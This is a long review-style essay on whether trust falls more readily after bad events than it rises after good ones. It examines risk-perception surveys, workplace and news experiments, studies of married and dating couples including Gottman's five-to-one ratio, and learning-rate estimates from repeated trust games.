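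Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how good and bad events involving genetically modified food would affect their trust. British public opinion leaned against the technology. Bad events had more impact overall, as in Slovic's study, but people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted the events in line with those views, which accounted for much of the pattern. Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad events still had more impact than good ones. This is some of the best evidence that prior attitudes don't explain the whole pattern, although the bad events may have been more informative.

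White and Eiser tested the role of the industry more directly by writing six good and six bad news items and presenting them as being about either nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news about pharmaceuticals raised trust more than bad news lowered it. In their 2005 paper, they reported more narrowly that the asymmetry was weaker for pharmaceuticals and that good policies had more impact than bad ones.

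The items were the same for both industries, so their wording can't explain the reversal. But the two industries differ in danger as well as in popularity. A person who doesn't particularly dislike nuclear power might still react strongly to bad news about a plant because an accident there could be catastrophic. Eiser and White also describe studies of food additives, where the hazards were less extreme. Bad news about food colourings had more effect than good news only among people who already disliked colourings. For vitamins, which most people like, good news tended to have more effect than bad news.

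People with different attitudes could respond differently to the same news even without a confirmatory bias. Suppose a nuclear plant reports a year without accidents. One resident thinks a well-run plant would report this 90% of the time and a badly run one 45% of the time, so the report doubles the odds that the plant is well run. Another agrees about well-run plants but thinks a badly run one would hide its accidents and also report a clean year 90% of the time, so the odds stay the same. Both residents follow Bayes' rule and disagree only about how honest badly run plants are.

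These surveys suggest that distrustful people give bad news the greater weight. Whatever the reason, this pattern conflicts with the learning-rate rule, under which the asymmetry ratio grows with a person's trust. A higher learning rate for bad events doesn't remove the conflict, because the ratio still grows with trust.

The clearest failure to find the asymmetry comes from a tourism study, *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations* (Eitzinger and Wiedemann, 2008), which surveyed 640 people online about safety measures and conditions at holiday destinations. These included phone coverage in remote areas, detailed warnings about dangerous weather and alcohol tests on ski slopes, according to *Presence of safety measures affects people's trust* (2008), a summary from the journal's publisher. Participants judged how much each measure would increase their trust if present and reduce it if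 absent. A measure's presence affected trust at least as much as its absence, and in some cases more.

Eitzinger and Wiedemann suggest that the asymmetry depends on the source of the risk, since tourists choose their risks and people who live near a nuclear plant usually don't. They also mention expectations, which may explain more. Few skiers expect to take an alcohol test, so a resort that tests exceeds their expectations, and one that doesn't test hasn't let them down. But people do expect a nuclear plant to keep honest records. Their survey also asked mostly about standing conditions, which resemble policies more than incidents, and White and Eiser found little or no asymmetry for policies even in the nuclear industry.

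Another proposal is that the two sides measured different things. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of the dispute, describes how Timothy Earle and others separate social trust from confidence. Social trust rests on shared values and survives bad news fairly well, while confidence rests on meeting objective standards, and a single failure can destroy it. On this account, Slovic found an asymmetry because he had measured confidence. That fits items about records and inspections, but researchers could easily label an attitude as confidence after seeing that it was fragile. A fair test would measure both attitudes in the same people after the same news.

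### Managers and new colleagues

Conchie and Burns (2008) studied trust at work, where people depend on employers and colleagues rather than on nuclear plant managers they rarely meet. For *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, they surveyed 393 student nurses in an experiment on how openly those responsible for managing risks communicated about dangers. Open communication raised the nurses' trust less than a lack of communication lowered it.

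The nurses then received further information about risks. Bad news lowered trust only among those whose trust was already low, and good news raised it only among those whose trust was already high. If the limits of the scale had caused this, the pattern would have been the opposite, since the scores of nurses with high trust had the most room to fall. A fixed asymmetry ratio can't reproduce the result either, because it implies that bad news lowers everyone's trust. The effects were weaker when Conchie and Burns measured what nurses intended to do instead of what they believed.

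*Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* tested whether first impressions of a new colleague affect later learning. In this preregistered experiment, Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade showed 204 employees in Switzerland a staged job interview. The interviewer revealed that the candidate had once emailed sensitive information to an entire department instead of to her supervisor. In one version, the candidate apologised. In the other, she denied the accusation and blamed unclear instructions. On a 7-point scale, average trust was 5.34 after the apology and 4.58 after the denial.

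All participants then learned that the candidate had worked hard for years to keep a local volleyball club going. Trust rose overall. The researchers had expected a larger rise if she had apologised, because the news would fit the better first impression. The rise was instead slightly larger after the denial, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.053). Participants seemed to add the good news to what they already thought.

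The news about the volleyball club did not raise people's willingness to give her an important task without monitoring her. Of the study's questions, that one comes closest to measuring trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The result makes sense, since volunteering at a club doesn't show that a person can handle confidential email. The experiment can't provide an asymmetry ratio, because no group received bad news at that stage, such as that she had neglected the club.

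### News about a stranger and trust in people generally

One person's conduct can also affect trust in others. In a study that Eiser and White describe, people who read that a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors in general. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, tested whether a news story would affect trust in people at large, which political scientists call generalized trust. The experiment ran online in mainland China in February 2023 with 1,973 participants. Liang registered the hypotheses the day before data collection began.

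Some participants read a story about a street seller of fried dough sticks who changed his frying oil every day. Others read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by not changing the oil for a long time, and a third group read no story. They all then rated on a 7-point scale whether most people can be trusted. Compared with no story, the good story raised generalized trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad story lowered it by 0.43.

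Unlike Slovic, Liang compared the answers of separate groups instead of asking people to predict their own reactions. To test the asymmetry, Liang added the two effects, which would sum to zero if they were equal in size. The sum was −0.201 (standard error 0.092), which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The ratio of the two effects is about 1.9 but very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.9, which includes both three to one and values close to equality.

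The comparison is also fair only if the two stories are equally strong. Liang treats them as equivalent because they are about the same subject and describe similar situations. But the manager broke a rule and put customers at risk, while the seller did more than customers could demand. A closer counterpart to the seller might be a cook who changes the oil a little less often than is ideal. The two characters also differ in status, and readers may see the restaurant manager as either more or less typical of business than the street seller.

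A newspaper has little reason to praise a seller for changing his oil unless other sellers don't. Readers could therefore conclude that this man is honest but the trade in general is not, which would limit how much the story raised their trust in most people. The bad story could likewise suggest that sellers are generally honest, since newspapers report violations partly because they are unusual.

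The control group read nothing, which also makes it hard to compare the strength of the two stories. Any article about frying oil might lower trust by, say, 0.1 standard deviations simply by reminding readers of food scandals. Compared with a neutral article on the subject, the good story would then have raised trust by 0.33 and the bad story would have lowered it by 0.33, so the topic alone would account for the entire asymmetry. Liang's experiment shows convincingly that both stories changed people's answers, but a neutral story about cooking oil would have made it a much better test of their relative strength.

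Liang also tested whether culture affects the asymmetry. Before the stories, half of the participants described what they had in common with family or friends and recalled a sacrifice for a group. The others described how they differed from family or friends and recalled a goal they had achieved alone. Liang expected the first exercise to encourage collectivist thinking and so reduce the negativity bias. It changed the effect of the good story by 0.065 standard deviations and the effect of the bad story by −0.008. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.106, so neither change was statistically significant.

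This null result is weak evidence that culture makes no difference. The margin of error is about 0.2, nearly as large as the effect of the good story, and the exercise shifted people's collectivism scores by only about 0.3 standard deviations. In an exploratory analysis, people who scored as more collectivist responded more to the good story. But they filled in the collectivism scale after reading the stories, which may have influenced their answers. The experiment also had no comparison group from a more individualist country, so it can't show whether the asymmetry is smaller in China than elsewhere.

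### From imagined news to real information

Questionnaires and invented stories let researchers compare events they could never stage, such as a toxic release and a cover-up, and change one detail at a time. These studies have shown fairly clearly that the asymmetry is larger for incidents than for policies, and that it can disappear or reverse when people like the industry. However, a ratio between one and two from such a study describes the particular events it listed, and people's real reactions may be smaller or larger than they predict.

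Eiser, Spears and Webley were able to study reactions to a real disaster because they had surveyed people in Britain about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and contacted them again afterwards. According to Eiser and White, opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to new ones, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still largely predicted their later ones. The survey measured attitudes to nuclear power, not trust in its managers, and there is no equally large piece of good news to compare with a nuclear disaster.

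Eiser and White also note that trust in public institutions fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s but then levelled out, and rose for some institutions. They take this as a reason to doubt that one mistake is enough to destroy trust. But the pattern is compatible with a moderate asymmetry. If bad news lowers trust twice as much as good news raises it, trust holds steady when good news arrives twice as often.

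In Caria (2022), entrepreneurs could hire workers for a task in which shirking carried no penalty, so completing it was a sign of trustworthiness. The entrepreneurs underestimated how trustworthy the workers were, so they hired and earned less. Some of them, chosen at random, then received real information about how workers had behaved before. Bad reports lowered their expectations, while good reports had no effect. This too conflicts with the learning-rate rule, since people who start out too pessimistic should have much to learn from good reports.

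## Observation and diary studies of married and dating couples

Married people have far more evidence about each other than Slovic's students had about an imaginary power plant. Psychologists have filmed couples arguing, followed them for years to see who divorced, and asked them to record each day what their partner did. This research produced the best-known number about negativity bias, the ratio of five good acts to one bad act in lasting marriages. Other studies of couples measure trust, which this ratio does not, and some of their results count against any fixed asymmetry between the effects of good and bad acts.

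### Where five to one comes from

John Gottman and Robert Levenson invited married couples to a laboratory and filmed them discussing a disagreement, while sensors recorded bodily reactions such as their pulse. For *Marital processes predictive of later dissolution* (1992), they studied 73 couples in 1983 and again in 1987.

Coders watched the recordings and marked what each spouse did as positive, such as agreeing or sharing a joke, or negative, such as an insult. Gottman and Levenson kept a running total for each spouse, adding the positive behaviours in each turn to speak and subtracting the negative ones. They called a couple regulated if both spouses' totals clearly rose during the discussion, and nonregulated otherwise. The nonregulated couples considered their problems more severe in 1983, were less satisfied with their marriages in both 1983 and 1987, and were at greater risk of breaking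 up. But only about one couple in eight had divorced by 1987.

The five-to-one ratio comes from coded discussions of this kind. While discussing a conflict, couples in stable marriages averaged about five positive behaviours for each negative one. The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* gives a ratio of 0.8 or less, meaning more negative behaviours than positive ones, as a sign of coming divorce.

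The average ratio among stable couples does not show the minimum ratio a couple needs to be stable. If half of the stable couples had a ratio of 2 and half had a ratio of 8, the average would be 5, but half would be well below it. The average also applies to a filmed argument, not to a couple's whole life together. The Gottman Institute acknowledges that couples are more polite when researchers are watching.

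The count also leaves out how strong each behaviour is. *Reading Others’ Emotions*, by Waldinger, Hauser and colleagues, describes a coding system that Gottman developed. Coders assign every instant of a discussion to one of 16 categories, of which ten are negative, five are positive and one is neutral. They don't record intensity, so a slightly contemptuous remark and a devastating one both count as contempt.

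Behavior coded as negative has not always harmed the marriage. Waldinger and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Gottman and Krokoff in which couples who expressed more anger were less satisfied at the time but became more satisfied later. An angry spouse may be raising a problem that the couple then solves.

### Why the count doesn't give the weight of a bad event

A couple can have five good events for each bad one even if good and bad events affect their trust equally, just as customers of the competent garage had 19 good visits for each bad one. Spouses may make fifty friendly remarks and ten unfriendly ones in an argument because that is how they talk, without any of the remarks changing their trust.

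Someone could object that small remarks do affect trust in real marriages. If every remark changes trust, but trust ends the year where it started, the falls must have cancelled out the rises. With five positive remarks for each negative one, a negative remark must then lower trust five times as much as a positive one raises it. Under these assumptions, the asymmetry ratio is indeed 5.

Even then, the couple may have no negativity bias. To apply the learning-rate rule, let *T* be the level of trust from 0 to 1, *n* the number of good events for each bad one, and *k* the learning rate for bad events divided by the rate for good ones. The rises and falls balance when

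*n* × (1 − *T*) = *k* × *T*, so *T* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*).

The table shows the level around which trust settles for a stable couple, with five good events for each bad one, and for a couple whose ratio of good to bad events the Gottman Institute treats as a warning.

| Good events per bad event | Learning rate for bad events ÷ rate for good events | Level at which trust settles | Fall ÷ rise at that level |
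|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

In every row, the fall divided by the rise equals the number of good events per bad event, because otherwise trust would still be changing. The learning rates therefore cannot be inferred from the count. In the first row, the couple learns at the same rate from good and bad events, so it has no negativity bias, even though the asymmetry ratio is 5.

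A modeller who used five to one as the ratio of learning rates would get the third row, in which happy couples trust each other only halfway. That describes a happy marriage poorly. The first and fourth rows show that stable and unstable couples could differ greatly in trust even if they learn in the same way, just because the stable couples treat each other better.

### How well the coded behaviour predicts divorce

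Much of the five-to-one ratio's fame comes from claims that Gottman can predict divorce with more than 90% accuracy. The highest of these figures, 93.6%, comes from a different 1992 study, by Buehlman, Gottman and Katz. They based their predictions on interviews in which couples told the story of their relationship, not on the ratio of positive to negative behaviour in an argument.

Richard Heyman and Amy Slep (2001), in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation*, criticised divorce predictions made without cross-validation, which means testing a formula on people other than those used to create it. With enough measurements, a researcher can nearly always find some combination that separates a few divorced couples from the rest, but part of that success will be luck. Heyman and Slep created a formula from half of a large survey sample and tested it on the other half, where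 it was much worse at picking out the couples who would divorce.

A formula that works on new couples can still be wrong about most of the couples it predicts will divorce, because divorce within a few years is fairly uncommon. Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2* gives a rough example. Its numbers correspond to 1,000 couples, of whom 160 will divorce, and a formula that is right about 80% of both groups. The formula correctly identifies 128 of the couples who will divorce, but it also wrongly predicts divorce for 168 of the 840 who will stay together. Of the 296 couples it predicts will divorce, only 43% do.

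The Gottman Institute replies that only the first of Gottman's seven studies looked for patterns after the outcomes were known. In the other six, it says, he started with a hypothesis, predicted who would divorce and then followed the couples. This answers part of the criticism, but a formula needs more than a hypothesis about which behaviours matter. It also needs a weight for each behaviour and a cut-off between the couples who will divorce and those who won't. If researchers choose the weights after they know who divorced, they still need to test the formula on new couples. The Institute also reports that each later study added variables, so the studies did not repeatedly test one fixed formula.

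The Institute calculates that blind guessing would have practically no chance of reaching 90% accuracy among 147 couples, of whom 17 divorced. This does not address the critics' concern that the formula may be fitted too closely to its sample. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since someone who predicted that all 147 couples would stay married would be right 88% of the time.

Gottman and Levenson themselves were more careful in *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), calling their model post hoc and putting the word "predict" in quotation marks. The model covered the 21 of 79 couples who had divorced within 14 years. Couples who showed a lot of uncontrolled emotion, both positive and negative, tended to divorce early. Those who showed little emotion of either kind tended to divorce later, so a quiet argument with few negative remarks did not mean the marriage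 was safe.

Other researchers have had mixed success confirming Gottman's results. Kim, Capaldi and Crosby (2007), in *Generalizability of Gottman and Colleagues’ Affective Process Models of Couples’ Relationship Outcomes*, observed 85 married or cohabiting couples from at-risk backgrounds at about age 21 and followed up roughly two and a half years later. Three behaviours that had predicted divorce in a 1998 study by Gottman and colleagues did not predict which of these couples broke up: men's refusal to accept influence from their partners, men's failure to calm a partner's negative emotion, and women's negative way of opening a discussion.

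This is a serious failure for the 1998 models, but it wasn't a test of the five-to-one ratio. The couples were also young, and not all were married, so the models might still hold for newlyweds like those Gottman based them on. The Gottman Institute points to successful replications of its divorce predictions by Rand Conger's group at Iowa State University.

Waldinger and colleagues give some independent support to the broader claim that emotion during conflict is related to how long couples stay together. They asked students and recent graduates with almost no training in coding emotions to rate recordings of 47 couples' arguments, then averaged the ratings. The ratings of hostility, distress, empathy and affection were linked to whether the couples were still together five years later. This suggests that the connection doesn't depend on the details of Gottman's coding rules.

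Hostile arguments may be a symptom of lasting personality traits. *Predicting marital distress and dissolution* (2006) studied 85 German couples before they married and again five years later. Hostility and neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions easily) distinguished couples who had separated or divorced from those still married. Communication only distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied couples among those still married. If hostile people both argue badly and leave more often, a count of bad behaviour can predict divorce even if no single act destroyed much trust.

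*The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* accepts that researchers have cross-validated few individual studies, but reasonably concludes that the studies agree enough to support confidence in some major patterns. Negative behaviour is probably a warning sign for a marriage, but the evidence for any particular predictive formula is much weaker.

A dispute about a similar number shows how readily people accept an exact ratio. In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada proposed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to one. They derived this threshold from equations for moving fluids. In 2013, Nicholas Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman showed that the pair had no valid reason to apply those equations to emotions. The journal then formally withdrew the mathematical model. Fredrickson still defended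 the looser claim that a higher ratio goes with greater well-being, which does not depend on the equations.

### Diaries of pleasing and displeasing acts

Diary studies come closer to measuring the effect of an ordinary event because they compare good and bad days in the same marriage. In *A behavioral analysis of the determinants of marital satisfaction*, Thomas Wills, Robert Weiss and Gerald Patterson (1974) had seven couples record their spouses' pleasing and displeasing acts for two weeks and rate their satisfaction each day. The researchers separated affectionate acts from instrumental ones, such as housework and other practical matters.

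According to *Emerging perspectives on couple communication* (Kelly, 2003), displeasing practical acts explained more of the daily variation in satisfaction than the other kinds of act, and later researchers replicated the finding. A forgotten bill might therefore predict a spouse's satisfaction that evening better than a kiss does.

But displeasing acts can explain more of the variation in satisfaction without having a greater effect per act, just as bad visits predicted which drivers switched garages even though good visits changed trust by as much. For example, each pleasing act might raise a day's satisfaction by 1 point and each displeasing act lower it by 1. If the daily number of pleasing acts has a standard deviation of 1, the number of displeasing acts has a standard deviation of 2, and the two vary independently, displeasing acts explain four times as much of the variation in satisfaction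 as pleasing acts do.

People also have to decide which acts were pleasing. When the researchers asked husbands to show more affection, one washed his wife's car and was surprised that neither she nor the researchers counted it as affection. Kelly notes that spouses agree only modestly on what happened during a day. Some of the link between displeasing acts and dissatisfaction could arise because people who are already unhappy notice more faults.

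Later diary studies found that the effect of an act depends on the state of the marriage. In a 1980 study by Neil Jacobson and colleagues, displeasing acts predicted daily satisfaction better than pleasing acts did in distressed couples, while the reverse was true in happy couples. The result for happy couples looks like a reversal of the asymmetry, but it might also occur because happy spouses do too few displeasing things for those acts to explain much of the variation in satisfaction.

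Jacobson, Follette and McDonald (1982) found that distressed spouses reacted more strongly than happy ones to both positive and negative recent events. This result is compatible with a constant ratio between reactions to negative and positive events. For example, an unkind act might lower a happy spouse's satisfaction by 2 points and a kind one raise it by 1, while the changes for a distressed spouse might be 4 and 2. If the ratio is constant, a modeller would need to vary only how strongly people react overall.

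The Institute for Family Studies' *Why the Little Moments in Marriage Matter* describes a larger study by Courtney Walsh, Lisa Neff and Marci Gleason. They recruited 171 childless couples who were in their first marriage and had been married for less than six months. The couples completed three 14-day sets of daily surveys over three years. Shared good moments seemed to protect satisfaction against a partner's negative behaviour.

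If this protection is real, an unkind act does less damage after many good days than after few. The learning-rate rule implies the opposite, because good days raise expectations and so increase the disappointment. However, couples with many good moments may differ in other ways, such as less stress at work or more patience. And all of these diaries recorded satisfaction, which can change without a change in trust. A wife may be annoyed that her husband forgot the shopping and still be certain that he would look after her if she fell ill.

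### Studies that measure trust in a partner

John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985) developed the best-known questionnaire for trust in close relationships in a study of 47 couples. It has three parts. Predictability concerns whether the partner behaves consistently, dependability concerns whether one can count on the partner's character, and faith concerns whether the partner will go on caring in situations that haven't arisen yet. Faith was the most closely related of the three to love and happiness in the relationship.

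The same event could affect these parts of trust differently. A husband who comes home late three nights in a row becomes less predictable, but his wife may not doubt that he cares about her. If she learns that he lied about where he was, her faith in him may fall as well. A model with a single trust score can represent these two events only as smaller and larger losses of trust.

To study how trust appears in conversation, Rempel, Michael Ross and Holmes (2001) had 35 married couples discuss a problem and examined how the spouses explained each other's behaviour. Spouses with high trust emphasised the good in their relationship. Those with medium trust engaged with the problem but dwelt on negative events and explanations. Those with low trust made more specific and less emotional statements, which kept the conflict from growing.

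Counting negative remarks could therefore be a misleading way to measure trust. Spouses with medium trust might make more negative remarks than spouses with low trust, because they still hope to change something and think it is safe to complain. The sample was small, and the study compared couples at only one time, so it can't show whether complaints increase or reduce trust.

Lorne Campbell and colleagues (2010) measured how much dating partners trusted each other and had them rate their relationship every day for two weeks, then discuss a conflict on film. People who trusted their partners less gave ratings that varied more from day to day. They may react more strongly to each event. Their partners may also behave less consistently, which would make both the low trust and the changing ratings reasonable.

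Campbell and colleagues used trust to explain how people's view of the relationship varied, but they did not track how trust itself changed after good and bad days. A longitudinal study by Jennifer Wieselquist and colleagues (1999) came closer to examining how trust develops. People grew to trust partners whom they saw putting the relationship first, for example by making a sacrifice. But this result concerns a partner's general pattern of behaviour, so it doesn't show the effect of a single sacrifice or selfish act.

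### How trust changes the memory of a bad event

People keep thinking about an event after it happens, whereas a model usually changes trust only once, immediately afterwards. In *Trust and biased memory of transgressions in romantic relationships*, Luchies, Rusbult and colleagues (2013) tested whether trust affects how people remember a partner's transgressions, meaning acts that broke the norms of the relationship.

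In the first of their four studies, members of dating couples reported every two weeks for six months whether their partner had done anything of this kind. They rated how severe it was, how much the partner had made amends and how much they had forgiven it. Later, they tried to recall those ratings. This design let the researchers compare the memory of an event with a report from soon after it happened.

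Across the four studies, people with greater trust remembered their partner's transgressions as fewer, less severe and less consequential than people with less trust did, even when their initial reports were the same. One study covered new romantic relationships and the others covered established ones. Commitment, satisfaction, self-esteem and attachment style (how securely a person tends to relate to others) did not explain the result. The effect appeared more reliably in memories of the partner's behaviour after a transgression than in memories of one's own behaviour.

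Earlier studies of memory in relationships had given less consistent results. Luchies and colleagues describe one in which people whose love had declined remembered having loved their partner less at the start than they had reported at the time. In another, the people most in love were the most likely to underestimate how much they had loved their partner a year earlier. *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events* reports a study in which partners were filmed in two arguments and asked about their own conduct a week later. Avoidant people, who are uncomfortable with closeness, remembered being less supportive than they had first reported, but only if they had been relatively distressed during the arguments. Luchies and colleagues argue that trust is a better predictor than love or attachment because it determines whether a person can safely think well of a partner who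 has hurt them.

This result makes it hard to assign a bad event a permanent weight. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a partner who forgets their birthday, and both rate it 6 out of 10 for severity. Six months later, Anna, who trusts her partner, remembers it as a 4, while Ben, who doesn't, remembers it as a 7. If their present trust depends partly on what they remember, the same event counts almost twice as much against Ben's partner as against Anna's. To represent this, a model would have to let trust change the stored record of past events.

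Comparing trusting and distrustful people does not alone show whose memory is inaccurate. Trusting people might remember a partner's offenses as milder than they were, distrustful people might remember them as worse, or both. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who easily let go of grievances will probably become more trusting as a result. Controlling for satisfaction and personality makes some other explanations less likely but cannot settle either question.

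If a survey asks people to recall the worst thing their partner did and to rate their trust, those with low trust may remember the event as worse than it was. The survey will then exaggerate how much trust people lose after bad events, because part of the apparent effect of a betrayal on trust will be an effect of low trust on memory.

An older result fits even less well with a fixed asymmetry. Luchies and colleagues cite work by Holmes and Rempel (1989), who asked people to think about a negative incident with their partner, a positive incident or no particular incident. People with high trust rated their partner's behaviour more favourably, and credited the partner with kinder motives, after thinking about the negative incident than in the other two cases. They appeared to be defending the relationship against the bad memory.

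The limits of the rating scale can't easily explain this result, as was also true for the student nurses whom Conchie and Burns surveyed. But Holmes and Rempel asked people to recall an incident, perhaps one they had already forgiven. The same people might react very differently on the day they discovered a new affair.

Luchies and colleagues accept the general negativity bias, the view that bad events have more impact than good ones, and consider memories of transgressions especially threatening for that reason. Trust may therefore fall sharply at first and then partly recover as the person comes to remember the transgression less harshly, though in a distrustful person it might stay low. A study that measured trust an hour after the transgression would find a larger asymmetry than one that did so six months later, and both could be accurate.

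None of these studies yields an asymmetry ratio for trust, and as of late 2026 no published diary study of couples appears to have reported one. Researchers could estimate this ratio by asking partners to rate their trust and record good and bad events every day, then comparing trust after events of similar size with trust on uneventful days. They would need participants whose trust has room to rise, and such people may be hard to find among couples who have chosen to stay together.

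## Laboratory games with real money and repeated partners

In a money game, the experimenter sets the value of each good or bad event and how often a partner behaves well, and records every choice the player makes. Diaries cannot show how large a kindness must be to match a forgotten birthday. If bad events moved trust further than good ones by a fixed factor, these games should show it. But estimates from similar learning models fitted to such games differ widely. In some studies the learning rate for bad outcomes is a tenth of the rate for good ones, and in others it is three times as high.

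### One round of each game

Fareri, Chang and Delgado (2012), in *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*, gave players $1 at the start of each round of a trust game. A player could keep the dollar, which ended the round, or invest it with a partner. An invested dollar became $3, and the partner either returned half ($1.50) or kept everything. Investing earns more on average than keeping the dollar if the partner shares more than two-thirds of the time, since two-thirds of $1.50 is $1.

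In this game, a bad event loses the player more money than a good event gains. Compared with keeping the dollar, investing gains the player 50 cents if the partner shares and loses $1 if the partner doesn't. Pärnamets, Granwald and Olsson (2018), in *Building and Dismantling Trust*, avoided this imbalance by making the gain and the loss both 10 points. Players could keep 10 points or invest them, and those who invested ended the round with 20 points if the partner shared and none otherwise.

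In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose cooperating means paying $1 to give the other player $3, and defecting means paying nothing. If both cooperate, each gains $2. If only one cooperates, that player loses $1 and the other gains $3. If both defect, neither gains anything. In a single round, a player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds with the same partner, though, defecting may lead the partner to stop cooperating.

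Cooperation in this game measures trust less directly than investment in a trust game does. A player may defect because they fear the partner will defect, or because they expect the partner to cooperate and hope to take advantage of that.

### How researchers fit the learning rates

A player who invests both before and after a betrayal may have lost a lot of trust or none, since the choice is the same. To estimate the change, researchers use the learning-rate rule with one rate for good outcomes and another for bad ones. Fareri's team did this as follows:

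1. The player's belief that a partner will share starts at 0.5.
2. If the player invests, the belief moves toward 1 when the partner shares and toward 0 when the partner doesn't, each at its own learning rate. If the player doesn't invest, the belief stays the same.
3. The belief multiplied by $1.50 is the expected value of investing, which the model compares with the $1 from keeping the money.
4. The model turns this comparison into a probability of investing, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^((1 − expected value) ÷ *β*)). A higher *β* means that the player's choices are more random.
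5. A computer searches for the two learning rates and the *β* that make the player's actual series of choices most probable.

Fareri and colleagues obtained average learning rates of 0.60 for good outcomes and 0.06 for bad ones, and an average *β* of 0.45. At the start, investing has an expected value of $0.75, and with these averages the model gives a 36% chance that the player invests. If the partner shares, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.80 and the chance of investing again rises to 61%. If the partner keeps the money, the belief falls only to 0.47 and the chance falls to 34%.

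A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the data better, even if the extra numbers correspond to nothing real. Researchers therefore compare models using a score that penalises each additional number. In this study, the model with two learning rates scored better than models in which players never learned, but the comparison did not include a model with a single learning rate for both outcomes.

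### Opposite results from similar games

Fareri and colleagues tested whether a first impression affects later learning. Participants first played a computerised ball-tossing game with three fictional partners. The "good" partner always threw the ball to them, the "bad" partner never did, and the neutral one divided the throws equally. Participants then played 24 rounds of the trust game with each partner, mixed with 24 rounds of a lottery that offered the same payoffs. All three partners shared about half the time, but participants invested less often with the bad one. In a second session, participants read short stories about the character of three new partners instead of tossing a ball.

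Li, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, used partners whose behaviour changed. At first, one shared in 70% of rounds and the other in 30%, and halfway through both switched to 50%. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the American study: participants had 5 yuan to invest and got 7.50 back if the partner shared.

The table gives the average fitted rates. The last column uses the formula from the discussion of couples to show where a player's belief would settle if a partner shared half the time. These values are approximate because the rates are averages across players.

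| Study | Players | Rate for good outcomes | Rate for bad outcomes | Bad ÷ good | Belief about a partner who shares half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fareri and colleagues, ball-tossing session | 18 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Fareri and colleagues, story session | 18 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Pärnamets and colleagues | 74 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues, partner who got worse | 72 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.24 |
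| Li and colleagues, partner who improved | 72 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

None of these numbers can safely be read as a direct measure of learning, although the Chinese results appear to support a three-to-one rule and the other two studies point in the opposite direction. A player with a belief of 0.24 would expect 1.80 yuan from investing 5, yet participants kept investing in about six rounds out of ten with the partner who had got worse. A belief of 0.91 would mean that people still expected almost certain repayment after watching a partner keep their money every second time.

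Players probably invest for reasons other than their expectations. Dunning and colleagues found that people often hand money to strangers even when their own estimates of the return don't justify it. A player who feels obliged to trust, or who simply finds investing more interesting, will keep investing after several betrayals. If the model can explain this only through beliefs, it will underestimate how much the betrayals affected the player, and the fitted rate for bad outcomes will be too low.

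The lottery in the American study supports this suspicion. The rates there were 0.62 for wins and 0.07 for losses, nearly the same as with partners, even though a lottery involves no betrayal. The cause of the low rate for bad outcomes was therefore not specific to trust.

Pärnamets and colleagues tested the alternative with a model that had a single learning rate and an added liking for investing, which raised the value of a partner's repayment. This model fitted 26 of the 74 players best, while the model with two rates fitted 22 best. A model with a single rate and nothing else fitted another 20 best, so models with equal rates for good and bad outcomes best described 46 of the 74 players. The differences in fit were small, so this evidence doesn't establish that people learn equally from good and bad outcomes. But the ratio of 0.31 in the table may come mostly from fitting the wrong model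 to players who liked to invest.

Fareri and colleagues dropped two participants who never had a good outcome with the bad partner, because there were no data to estimate their rate for good outcomes. The exclusion was statistically sound, but the method can't measure people who give up on a partner before anything good happens, and these may be the people who react most strongly to betrayal.

Even within one study, the rates varied with the partner's reputation. In the ball-tossing session, the rate for good outcomes was 0.68 with the good partner and 0.48 with the bad one, while the rate for bad outcomes was 0.08 with the good partner and 0.16 with the bad one. Players gave more weight to outcomes that agreed with their first impression, as in the surveys about nuclear power. The statistical evidence for these differences was fairly weak, and the rate for bad outcomes was still lower than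 the rate for good ones with both partners.

The Chinese players also rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 9. During the first half, trust in the partner who shared 70% of the time rose by 1.71 points, from 4.10 to 5.81, while trust in the partner who shared 30% of the time fell by only 0.67, from 4.25 to 3.58. Trust in the more reliable partner fell to 4.35 after that partner got worse, so it was lost about as easily as it was gained. Trust in the less reliable partner recovered to 4.01. These ratings do not depend on a learning model, and they are not evidence that trust falls three times as readily as it rises.

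### The partner's conduct across 68 studies

*Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of trust in repeated games, pooling 68 studies with 8,285 participants. It measured learning as the change, in standard deviations, from a player's first investment or trust rating to the last. The share of the multiplied money that the partner returned had by far the strongest influence. For every additional ten percentage points returned, the change in investment was about 0.3 standard deviations more positive. The player's age, country and gender made no reliable difference.

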